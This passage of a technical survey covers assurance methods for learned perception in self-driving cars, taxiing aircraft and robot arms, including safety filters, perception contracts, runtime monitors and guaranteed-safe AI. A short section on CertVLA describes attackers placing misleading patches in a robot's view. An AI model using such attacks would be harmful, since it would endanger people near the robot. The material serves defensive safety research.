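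The best possible switching rule under these rewards is provably safe if any safe rule exists. Training may not find that rule, so the only evidence that the trained networks are safe comes from tests. The networks had no violations in 100 random runs of each of five scenarios, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per scenario.

The learned rule often kept the advanced controller active for longer than the rule based on reachable sets. In a cruise control scenario, the advanced controller was active 65% of the time under the learned rule and 20% under the reachability rule. For an aircraft following another among obstacles, it was active 89% and 48% of the time, respectively. But in a simpler scenario with one obstacle, the reachability rule kept it active for longer, 78% of the time compared with 53%.

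The fallback can be a learned component too. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five networks that each estimate how safe a state is, together with a learned fallback for each. They used conformal prediction to correct the estimates for overconfidence. In their simulation, a car has to overtake another while avoiding oncoming traffic. These are the shares of 50 runs that ended in a collision or off the road:

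| Safety filter | Violations |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Best single filter | 2% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| All five filters combined | 4% |

The ensemble did not outperform the best single filter, but developers may not know in advance which filter is best. The ensemble leaves the normal controller in charge as long as at least one filter classifies its next step as safe. This limits needless interventions, but a single filter that wrongly classifies a step as safe can prevent a necessary intervention.

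Tabbara and colleagues also use fresh test runs to statistically bound the complete system's failure rate. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which would support a failure rate below about 12% with 95% confidence.

### Perception errors in the guard

Every method so far assumes that the guard receives the true state. If the car's monitor uses the same camera and network as the advanced controller, and every distance estimate is 5 m too long, the monitor intervenes 30 m from the obstacle instead of 34 m. A car with the weakest permitted brakes then hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

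If the error has a known bound ε, the filter can allow for it. Dean and colleagues call the result a measurement-robust control barrier function. The filter evaluates the condition at the estimated state x̂ and subtracts a margin:

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants bound how much an error in the state can change each part of the original condition. L₁ applies to the part of ḣ that does not depend on the command, L₂ to α(h), and L₃ to the part of ḣ that the command multiplies. The margin grows with the size of the command, ‖u‖, because a larger command based on a wrong state can do more harm.

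For the braking car, only the distance is uncertain, and ḣ does not depend on the distance. L₁ and L₃ are therefore zero, and L₂ is k. Writing ĥ for the value of h at the estimated distance, the rule becomes

a ≤ b(k(ĥ − ε)/v − 1)

This treats the obstacle as if it were ε metres closer than estimated. With ε = 4.7 m and k = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s is not allowed to accelerate once the estimated distance falls to 58 m, rather than 53.3 m.

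The margin can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. If the estimate is exact and the car is already close to its stopping distance, the rule may require more than full braking. Filters of this type usually allow violations of the condition in such cases but penalise them heavily. Full braking still keeps the car safe if it starts from any state inside the invariant, but for other machines the theorem no longer applies once the filter has violated the condition.

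Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a real Segway with a 2 m limit on how far it could travel. It estimated its position with a camera, and they set the error bound ε to 0.4 m after comparing the estimates with more accurate measurements. Driven forward at 1 m/s with the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the 2 m limit after 6.7 s, although its estimated position stayed on the safe side. With the robust filter, both its true and estimated positions stayed on the safe side. The guarantee is semi-formal because the error bound and some of the constants in the margin came from samples.

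A fixed bound fails when the images become much harder. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) therefore increases the margin with a measure of how unfamiliar the current image is. Yun and Azizan simulated a four-legged robot whose network had learned to locate a sphere in high-contrast scenes, then replaced the sphere with a cube and washed out the picture to imitate dense fog. With an ordinary filter with no error margin, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 in familiar scenes. With the adaptive margin, it never collided.

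The adaptive margin did not always cover the error, however. In a separate test, a model car used a laser scanner to avoid obstacles of unfamiliar shapes. One version of the method had no collisions in 1,000 runs, even though its margin covered the error in the distance only 21% of the time. The robust theorem can't explain the absence of collisions. The method also depends on recognising unfamiliar measurements, which is itself difficult.

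### A second sensing channel

Another remedy is to give the safety filter its own sensors. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) ask what minimum requirements every self-driving car must satisfy and how to verify them. Their company, Mobileye, argues for two complete, redundant perception systems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Testers can then check two moderately reliable systems instead of one extremely reliable one.

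Suppose the camera and a second channel each miss the obstacle in one run in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects it. If the failures are independent, both channels miss it in one run in a million. To demonstrate this rate directly with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million runs without a joint failure, compared with about 3,000 failure-free runs for each channel.

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as fog that affects both the camera and a lidar. This cause alone makes both channels fail in one run in 10,000. Their other failures coincide by chance less than once in a million runs, which adds little to the total. Joint failures are therefore about a hundred times more frequent than if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel that fails in the same fog would not prevent the failures that fog causes.

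Testing each channel separately cannot show how often both fail together. If the joint failure rate were one in 10,000, testers who ran both channels together 3,000 times would still have a 74% chance of seeing no joint failure. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 joint runs, which must include enough fog. The saving from redundancy therefore depends on an independence assumption that takes many joint runs to test.

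*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that engineers should judge sensing failures by the redundancy and independence of the whole system, and that a failure matters only if it prevents the car from following its safety model. For the braking car, testers should therefore look for common causes that make both channels fail at about 35 m, where the perception contract is tight.

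A second channel can also help after the first has failed completely. De Niz gives the example of a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s². Its lidar has a range of 20 m, just enough to stop from 20 m/s. Its sonar has a range of only 5 m, just enough to stop from 10 m/s. If the lidar fails at 20 m/s, the vehicle brakes at once and slows to 10 m/s after 15 m. The last lidar reading covered 20 m, so 5 m of checked road remain, and the sonar can take over. These figures leave no reserve for reaction time or for obstacles that move into the remaining road.

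### Needless interventions

A car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle also brakes for false alarms from both. If each channel raises a false alarm in one run in 1,000, independently of the other, the car brakes needlessly in about two runs in 1,000. Requiring both channels to agree would cut this to one in a million, but the car would then miss the obstacle in about two runs in 1,000. No voting rule for two channels reduces both false alarms and misses.

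Emergencies are rare, so most interventions by even a good guard may be needless. If a real emergency occurs in one drive in 10,000 and the guard brakes needlessly in one drive in 1,000, ten out of eleven interventions are needless. Full braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers may switch the guard off if it often brakes needlessly.

Caution also reduces performance. In Yun and Azizan's test with the laser scanner, both versions of the adaptive margin prevented all collisions, but the car got stuck in 66% of runs with the more cautious version and 4% with the other. Musau and colleagues measured how often their guard let the camera-based network drive when the car had to estimate its own position. With no allowance for errors in the model of the car's motion, the network drove 77% of the time. With an allowance of 45% in the model's parameters, it drove only 1.6%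 of the time, so a guard like that is safe mainly because it replaces the network.

An over-cautious filter can cause accidents. The filter with the largest safety correction was the worst of Tabbara and colleagues' five. They suspect that it activated its learned fallback too often and too early, in states that had rarely occurred in training, where the fallback behaved unpredictably. A verified fallback would not have this problem inside its recoverable set.

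### When no safe fallback exists

Sometimes no command can prevent a collision, for example when another car suddenly swerves into the lane. Musau and colleagues note that ruling out such situations would require predicting everyone's movements indefinitely far into the future. A fallback controller or safety filter can only make these situations rarer by acting earlier.

Acting earlier may mean slowing down before any obstacle is visible. If fog cuts the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible from 60 m to 30 m, the car has no safe fallback at 20 m/s, because it needs 33.3 m to stop. It has to slow to about 18 m/s (66 km/h) as soon as visibility drops. The guard must therefore monitor the sensors' current range as well as their output.

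An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre it can sustain. In the formation flights that Miller and colleagues simulated, the fallback follows a point directly behind the leading aircraft without accelerating to catch up. They could calculate a recoverable set only for the much simpler cruise control scenario. For the aircraft, the reachability rule they used for comparison checked for collisions only within a limited time, which does not guarantee safety.

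An aircraft with room to turn could circle at a safe altitude, but only until it runs low on fuel. Its state is therefore recoverable only if it has enough fuel to reach a runway and can land there without the failed component.

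## Detecting and correcting wrong perception during operation

Mitra and colleagues explain that a car on the road cannot check whether each new estimate satisfies the perception contract, because the contract lists the acceptable estimates for each true state and the car does not know the true state. For example, if the network returns 44 m, the estimate is within the 4.7 m limit when the obstacle is 42 m away but outside it when the obstacle is 35 m away.

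The car can also work out which true states are compatible with the estimate and act as if it were in the worst of them. And it can monitor information it does have, such as the weather or the network's internal activity, for signs that the estimates have become unreliable.

### Using the contract in reverse

Miao and colleagues turn the contract M around. Its *preimage* for an estimate y is the set of all true states in which the contract allows y:

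M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set.

Suppose the contract for the braking car allows distance estimates up to 25% too long, because that is the worst error in fog. If the network returns 42 m, the obstacle is at least 42/1.25 = 33.6 m away. The car assumes the distance is 33.6 m and brakes. At 20 m/s, it brakes at every estimate up to about 44 m.

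With a fixed error limit such as 4.7 m, the preimage adds nothing, because subtracting 4.7 m from every estimate and braking at 35.3 m is the same as braking at an estimated 40 m. The preimage is useful when the size of the error varies. If a separate sensor shows that the air is clear, and errors in clear air never exceed 5%, an estimate of 42 m means the true distance is at least 40 m. The car can then hold its speed until the estimate falls to about 37 m.

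With several state variables, it is less obvious which state in the preimage is the worst. Miao and colleagues use a risk function J, which assigns a number to each state. J must be chosen so that a command that keeps the system inside its invariant R from one state also does so from every safe state of equal or lower risk. At each step, the correction picks the riskiest state in both the preimage and R, and the controller treats it as an exact measurement.

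Safety follows by induction. Suppose the true state is in R. By conformance it is also in the preimage, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller is safe with exact measurements, so its command would keep the system in R if it started from the chosen state. By the condition on J, the same command also keeps the system in R from the true state.

For braking at a known speed, the condition on J is easy to meet, because a command that is safe at 34 m is also safe at 50 m. The condition is harder to meet for steering. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk with the distance from the lane centre. By that measure, cars at the left and right edges of the lane are equally risky, but the command that keeps the first on the road drives the second off it. If the preimage reaches both sides of the lane, the command chosen for its riskiest state may steer the car off the road.

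The method also can't make up for the network failing to detect obstacles at close range. If the network sometimes returns "road clear" with an obstacle 35 m ahead, the preimage of "road clear" includes that situation, so the car would have to brake on every empty road.

### The cruise-control experiment

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on the 54 simulated scenarios mentioned earlier, in which one car follows another along a lane. The scenarios combine three tracks (a left-hand bend, a right-hand bend and a straight), six kinds of weather and three steering controllers based on entries to a racing competition. All of them use the same speed controller, which holds a constant speed and brakes hard if a collision threatens.

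The object detector YOLO finds the car ahead, and LaneNet finds the lane. The software uses their outputs and a depth camera to compute the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the angle to the lane. A run is unsafe if the car hits the one ahead or leaves its lane.

Miao and colleagues learned the preimage directly from data instead of deriving it from a contract. A safe controller drove for three hours in 20 kinds of weather while they recorded 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. They used 80% of the pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The network takes an estimate and returns a possible true state. Each run draws new weights, so repeated runs on the same estimate return different states, which together serve as the preimage.

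All nine scenarios under a clear sky stayed safe with the correction. Of the 45 scenarios that were unsafe without it, 33 (73%) became safe. The results differ greatly between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Stanley (steers by angle and offset) | 15 | 12 | 3 |
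| Kinematic (simple path geometry) | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the logs of the 12 failed scenarios, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state lay outside the learned preimage, so the theorem did not apply. They expect any method that learns the preimage from data to have this weakness.

This explains why there was no guarantee, but not fully why these 12 runs ended badly. In the separate test data, the true state was outside the preimage in 8.8% of cases, so the 33 successful runs probably had such moments too. All three controllers used the same perception networks and learned preimage, so the kinematic controller must either tolerate violations better or keep the car in states where they are rarer. The 73% figure therefore depends heavily on which steering controllers were tested.

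The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. They could not be compared with the uncorrected runs, which had ended in accidents. For a given track and controller, the delay was nearly the same in fog as under a clear sky, although one would expect more caution in fog. Completion time may be a poor measure of caution here, since the speed controller holds a constant speed until there is a risk of collision.

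### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A preimage learned from recordings is of little use when the camera captures something absent from them. Many monitors therefore check for unfamiliar inputs. A simple monitor stores the network's internal activity for many training examples and measures the distance between the activity for a new input and the nearest stored activity.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor of this kind and several others on a detector that finds road users in laser scans. They counted a scan as an error if the detector missed a road user, or misplaced one by more than 3 m, in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. This happened in 15% of the 6,019 test scans. Their own monitor, TRIM, is a small network trained to recognise such errors from summary statistics of the detector's activity over four scans, which span 1.5 seconds.

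The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm on an error-free scan when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the errors.

| Monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest training examples | 87% |
| TRIM, one scan | 82% |
| TRIM, four scans | 76% |

Even the best of these could not be used to trigger braking, because it raises an alarm on 79% of all scans and more than four-fifths of its alarms are false. With a threshold that catches only half of the errors, it still raises a false alarm on 24% of the error-free scans. The detector's confidence predicts errors worse than chance, probably because scans with a missed road user tend to contain many other road users that the detector recognises with high confidence.

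Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions that warn in advance. Warnings half a second ahead (10 m of road at 20 m/s) were about as accurate as warnings about the current scan, but at 2.5 seconds false alarms rose to 87%. Some of these early warnings may be trivial, because a road user that the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later.

Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to danger, because a network may handle a strange-looking street well and fail on an ordinary one. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supervisory signal and do not claim that it can assure safety on its own.

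### Monitoring the operating domain

A different kind of monitor checks whether the whole system is known to work in the current conditions, without using the camera. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) built one for the taxiing aircraft and its network, TaxiNet, in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*.

They first described the operating domain in Scenic, a programming language for probability distributions over scenes. In their program, the time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains in a third of the cases, and the aircraft starts up to 8 m from the centre line and up to 30° off course. A toolkit called VerifAI drew 500 scenes from this description and ran the complete system in each one in a flight simulator. It labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would stay close enough to the centre line shortly afterwards. An algorithm used these labels to learn a decision tree, a short list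 of yes-or-no questions leading to an alarm or no alarm.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in TaxiNet's output. But in many runs the aircraft still drifted off the centre line near the 1,000-foot markers, where long black skid marks covered the line. The monitor could not detect this from its inputs.

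A second monitor also received information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. It raised an alarm after ten steps on a marked stretch. A simple stand-in for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended. Short stretches needed no alarm because the aircraft recovered from them.

The braking car has less time for a delay like this. It takes its first image of the obstacle at 60 m and its tenth at 42 m. If an alarm needs ten bad images, the car has less than 7 m left before it must brake at full force.

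Torfah and colleagues weighted the training so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations, accepting more false alarms in exchange. They give no rates for either, so the experiment shows that such a monitor can work but not how well. They also warn against trying to eliminate missed dangers entirely, because people learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

The operating domain has to consist of things the system can observe. The simulator supplies the positions of skid marks, but a real aircraft would need a map of them or a second vision system. Mitra and colleagues point out that a car may similarly lack the true positions of other vehicles. The monitor has to use the observable quantities to predict whether the unobservable ones are still within the domain.

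### Monitors with statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction can detect when a classifier's answer is too uncertain to use. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) computes a set of possible labels by comparing each new input with labelled examples. If the set contains one label, the system uses it. If it contains several, the system raises an alarm. An empty set means that no label fits, which may indicate an unfamiliar input.

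In tests on a wall-following robot, speaker recognition and German traffic signs, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit and the method raised few alarms. Each alarm concerns the current input and gives no advance notice.

The limit applies to all inputs together, including those that trigger an alarm. If the sets miss the right label in 1% of cases and 20% of inputs trigger an alarm, up to 1.25% of the answers the system uses may be wrong. The method also works less well on sequences, where a single image may contain too little information for a confident answer. Boursinos and Koutsoukos mention a version that keeps querying the sensors until only one label remains. The braking car travels another 2 m for each additional image.

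A *predictive monitor* estimates, from the system's present state, whether the system will violate its safety requirement within a given time. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, explain that a model checker could determine this exactly, up to the accuracy of the system model, but is usually too slow to run during operation. They instead use the model checker to label many example states in advance and train a neural network to reproduce those labels. Conformal prediction then bounds how often the network is wrong and identifies unreliable predictions that the system should reject.

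The warning time is how far ahead the model checker looked, so developers can match it to the time the fallback needs. They can also choose the error rate, but the bound on it holds only if the states encountered in operation are exchangeable with the calibration states.

The braking car doesn't need a learned monitor, because comparing d with v²/2b gives the exact answer. But either method gives the wrong answer if it receives the wrong distance. Cairoli and colleagues therefore also treat systems with only partial, noisy measurements of their state. A monitor for such a system can learn to allow for the noise if the noise in operation resembles the noise in its training data.

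### Does the error endanger the car?

Most of these monitors check whether perception is wrong, but many errors are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a network called SPARQ to estimate the consequences of an error.

SPARQ receives the scene as the car perceives it, the position and speed of an object that perception may have missed, and the car's planned path. It classifies the plan as safe, risky or critical, and picks a better one if necessary. To create the training data, Chakraborty and colleagues typically deleted one vehicle from a scene of recorded Las Vegas traffic. A planner then chose a path for the scene without that vehicle, and the researchers put the vehicle back and scored the path using a set of ranked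 traffic rules.

They report 8.1% false positives and 8.5% false negatives overall. For critical plans, SPARQ can be compared with a worst-case method, which rejects any plan that crosses an area the missed vehicle could physically reach:

| Method | Critical plans detected | Share of critical warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Worst-case reachable set | 99% | 30% |

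The worst-case method misses far fewer dangerous plans, but it often rejects every plan except stopping. For both methods, a larger share of warnings would probably be false in everyday traffic than in this test, because every test scene contained an artificial perception failure.

SPARQ evaluates about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, during which the braking car travels half a metre. It can start only after another monitor has reported where the missed object is. In the tests, SPARQ received the exact position and speed of the deleted vehicle. TRIM could not provide the location, because it detects only that something is missing. If another monitor located 80% of the missed vehicles and SPARQ recognised 92% of the resulting dangers, together they would catch about 74%. Chakraborty and colleagues leave robustness to new places and driving styles to future work.

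### Assurance for the monitor itself

SPARQ, TRIM and the learned preimage are learned components, and none has a proof of its own. Torfah and colleagues state that a monitor must be more trustworthy than the system it protects. If the monitor is another neural network, it seems to need its own monitor, and so on. A proof about the rest of the system does not remove this problem. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers cannot directly monitor every verified property in operation, and that a monitor's validity depends on how correctly its data represent the physical state. For example, the car's invariant d > v²/2b is proved, but checking it during operation requires the true d.

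Giving the monitor an easier task and better inputs is one way to stop the regress. Torfah and colleagues advise against using the camera images or TaxiNet's own output as inputs. A clock and a weather report are much more reliable, and a small decision tree is simple enough for a person to read or a program to verify. VerifAI can also search for situations in which the system fails despite its monitor. However, such a monitor can miss failures caused by things its inputs don't capture, such as the skid marks. Adding inputs reduces these gaps but makes the monitor harder to understand.

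Some monitors need no learning. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) combines checks against sensor data with plausibility checks, and reports that these reliably detect speed and position errors large enough to matter for safety. For the braking car, a plausibility check could require the distance to a stationary obstacle to fall by 2 m between images at 20 m/s, so a jump from 42 to 52 m would be flagged as an error. But if every estimate is 5 m too long, the distances still fall by 2 m each time, and only a comparison with another sensor can reveal the mistake. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) proposes a hierarchy of checks on the detector's list of objects and reports that they reliably find missed objects with very few false alarms.

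Engineers can also derive a monitor by proof. Mitra and colleagues describe using the weakest assumptions computed for the taxiing aircraft as monitors. The version that refers only to estimates works here because the system has access to its own estimates. Within the model, such a monitor misses no danger and warns as soon as an estimate breaks the assumption. However, it raises false alarms because this version is stricter than necessary.

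Where a learned monitor is unavoidable, it can be useful even if it misses some failures. If perception fails dangerously in 1% of approaches and the monitor catches 90% of these failures in time, the rate of uncaught failures is 0.1%. If the monitor catches all of 29 independently collected failures, testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90%. However, collecting 29 failures at the 1% rate takes about 2,900 approaches, roughly as many as testing the 0.1% rate directly. Testers save effort only if they reuse the recorded failures to test later versions of the monitor or provoke failures deliberately, for instance by driving in fog or deleting vehicles from recordings. Provoked failures support the 90% figure only for the causes the testers thought of.

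## Systems in which one large model both perceives and decides

Suppose the makers of the braking car replace both the camera network and the braking rule with one large network that receives images and returns a braking command. In the loop equation, the perception module h and the controller g merge into a single function π:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t), e))

The network may still encode the distance to the obstacle in its internal values, but it doesn't output a distance estimate. Perception contracts, conformal bounds on the distance error and filters with an error margin all need that estimate.

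An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands or a planned path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also follows instructions given in words. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes VLAs as models pretrained on images and text, then extended to generate a robot's movements.

### What is lost without a distance estimate

Some guarantees are still possible when one network both perceives and decides. Engineers can write a contract for the network's commands instead of its estimates, requiring it to brake fully whenever the true distance is v²/12 + 0.1v or less. Testers can also compute a conformal bound from 999 approaches if they score each one by the true distance at which the car starts to brake fully and keeps braking.

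But these results are harder to reuse. Suppose the makers learn that worn brakes may deliver only 5 m/s² instead of 6, which increases the stopping distance to 40 m. With a separate distance estimate and an error bound of 4.7 m, they can raise the braking threshold to 46.7 m and repeat a few lines of algebra. Most of what they know about the camera's errors remains useful. They would have to retrain the single network and drive the approaches again.

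The command contract also works only because the car has one correct response, which is to brake. If the car may also steer around the obstacle, a network that swerves smoothly at 34 m violates the contract without endangering anyone. A contract on estimated positions would work for both braking and swerving, but a contract on commands has to define every acceptable manoeuvre in every traffic situation.

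Runtime checks are also less effective. A monitor can compare an estimated distance of 42 m with a radar reading of 35 m, but it can't determine from the command "hold the speed" whether the network has misjudged the distance or missed the obstacle.

The learned image models described earlier do not need a distance estimate, but Geng and colleagues tested theirs with networks far smaller than those that now drive cars.

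### End-to-end systems in 2025 and 2026

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end driving systems. Tesla's system uses only cameras. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end system, and Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task.

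NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving VLA that NVIDIA offers carmakers. It has about 2 billion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as VGG-16, the large image classifier in the verification competition. It takes in video from cameras around the car and returns a planned path, writing out its reasoning only when needed. Going from image to path takes 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which the braking car travels 3.2 to 3.8 m, so a braking rule would need that much extra reserve.

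Several European projects use NVIDIA's Hyperion computers and sensors, which carmakers can combine with the Alpamayo software or their own. None of the projects was running as a full commercial service in October 2026, as Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, has kept explicit descriptions of the scene. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of Waymo's model exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, but the model also outputs objects and road features that the car uses to check its plans. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path.

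### Zheng and colleagues' assurance stack

Zheng and colleagues propose a more thorough separation in their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a research agenda published in October 2026. They consider verifying a whole general-purpose model a distant technical prospect, so they would use large models to help interpret the scene, write specifications and generate tests, but would not trust them as final authorities. A Simplex architecture limits what the learned part may do during operation.

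The large model's output first goes into a symbolic world model, which explicitly describes objects, their properties and their relations. For a pedestrian, the description should include the position, the period for which the observation is valid, the uncertainty and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. If the evidence is insufficient, the output should be "unknown".

Engineers then have three things to verify, which the braking car can illustrate:

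- *Contracts* include the perception contract described earlier, which limits overestimates of the distance to less than 4.7 m.
- *Interfaces* must preserve the meaning of the data. If the distance comes from an image taken 0.19 s earlier, it is already 3.8 m too long when it arrives, which uses up most of the 4.7 m. A check that the value is a number in metres would not detect this.
- *Transformations* convert one description into another. Suppose perception returns "obstacle at 35 m, probability 40%", and a program turns everything below 50% into "road clear". The result has the right format, but the conversion has removed the warning.

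Parts of this architecture exist. NeuroSymLand turns a drone's perception outputs into statements with probabilities, then uses a reasoning program to assess a landing site from them. TARGET uses a large model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. Ordinary programs then check the translation and turn it into simulated test scenarios.

TARGET resembles the workflow that Zheng and colleagues call *propose-verify-refine*. A large model proposes a specification, program or proof, an independent tool checks it, and the model uses any counterexample to try again. For the braking car, a model might propose that the car may hold its speed whenever d > v²/2b. A solver finds a counterexample in which the rule lets a car 34 m away hold its speed of 20 m/s, but at the next decision the car is 32 m away and needs 33.3 m to stop. The model adds the missing term vT, and the solver accepts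 the rule.

The solver cannot check whether the real computer decides every 0.1 s, or whether the rule captures what the regulator meant. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole stack has this limit. If perception leaves a pedestrian out of the scene description, all later reasoning can be formally correct even though the description it relies on is wrong.

### The case against explicit interfaces

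A symbolic description contains only what its designers thought to include. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes beside it are free, a list of objects and drivable lanes could make the road look passable, but a vision-language model can recognise that the self-driving car should turn around.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that the modular approach was much easier to debug. According to Understanding AI, he told a conference that Tesla abandoned it because "codifying human values was really difficult". *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), in the Chinese trade newspaper China Automotive News, repeats the common argument that modular systems lose information and add delay between stages, but gives no measurements.

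Benchmark results show that a planner can do well without an explicit interface. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a driving policy in simulation with privileged information, then trains a camera-only planner to reproduce the paths this policy chooses. The planner achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks without imitating human drivers. NVIDIA reports that training Alpamayo 2 Edge by trial and error in simulation improved its driving performance by 48.9%. Neither result shows how much an interface reduces performance. Measuring that would require comparing two systems with the same data, sensors and computing power, only one of which has to pass everything through a list of objects.

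Waymo accepts part of the argument, recommending fewer, larger models in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what matters. But its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Neither source gives figures for this comparison, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour Waymo because of its head start.

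The dispute looks less stark if the monitor, rather than the advanced controller, uses the explicit distance estimate. The Simplex proof requires an estimate only from the monitor, so an end-to-end network can use everything in the image while a separate channel measures the distance for the override. NVIDIA's design would allow this. According to Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a conventional driving system runs beside the reasoning model, each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer selects one.

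The strength of such a design's guarantee depends on the guard. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent but also "AI-based", so the layer is not a small verified program and needs evidence of its own.

### Safety filters for robot arms

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a control barrier function to an existing VLA that moves a robot arm. Their filter, AEGIS, has to reconstruct the state that the VLA never reports:

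1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and the image, and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. A program discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster and encloses it in an ellipsoid.
4. The filter changes the VLA's command as little as possible while keeping the gripper, also enclosed in an ellipsoid, away from the obstacle.

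Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids enclose the real objects. They tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the way:

| Robot's freedom of movement | Measure | VLA alone | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting only | Episodes without a collision | 18.7% | 77.9% |
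| Shifting only | Tasks completed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Shifting and turning | Episodes without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Shifting and turning | Tasks completed | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The improvement is large, but with full freedom of movement the arm still collided in 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or discarded too many of its points. The theorem covers only the gripper, and other parts of the arm may also have hit something. The control calculation takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step, so computing time is not the problem.

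The test also bounds the collision rate of the whole system without assuming anything about its parts. With 95% confidence, at least about 67% of new episodes drawn in the same way would be free of collisions. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's, but it includes the perception errors.

Filters can also disrupt the task. In the longest tasks with full freedom of movement, AEGIS reduced the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training, where the model behaves erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training on more varied demonstrations. A filter can also keep the robot safe at the edge of an obstacle without guiding it around. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by keeping the safety condition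 strict and adding a preference for commands that lead past the obstacle and back to the task.

### A formal certificate for a VLA

*CertVLA* (2026) proves a bound on the VLA's own commands when an attacker places a misleading patch, such as a printed sticker, in the robot's view. The method covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. If its check succeeds throughout a run, every command is within a fixed tolerance of a command the model would have given for a masked image without the attack. This holds even if the patch moves between images.

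The certificate covers consistency but not safety. If the VLA would have hit a cup even with no sticker present, it may still hit the cup when the certificate is valid. A second result guarantees that the robot completes its task, but only for tasks that meet an additional condition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea of proof against a model from machines like the braking car to AI systems in general. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

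- A *world model* describes how the system's environment behaves and responds to it.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* supplies a proof, or a comparable assurance, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The earlier braking proof fits this scheme. Its world model is the equations of motion with a guaranteed braking rate, its specification is that d stays above zero, and its verifier is KeYmaera X. The proposal is ambitious because it also covers AI systems whose effects are too complex to describe in a few lines.

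*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research direction, and one approach it includes is to have an AI write what it has learned as ordinary, verified code. It says this may fail for perception because a physicist can program an algorithm to steer a rocket, but not the one they use to recognise their own mother.

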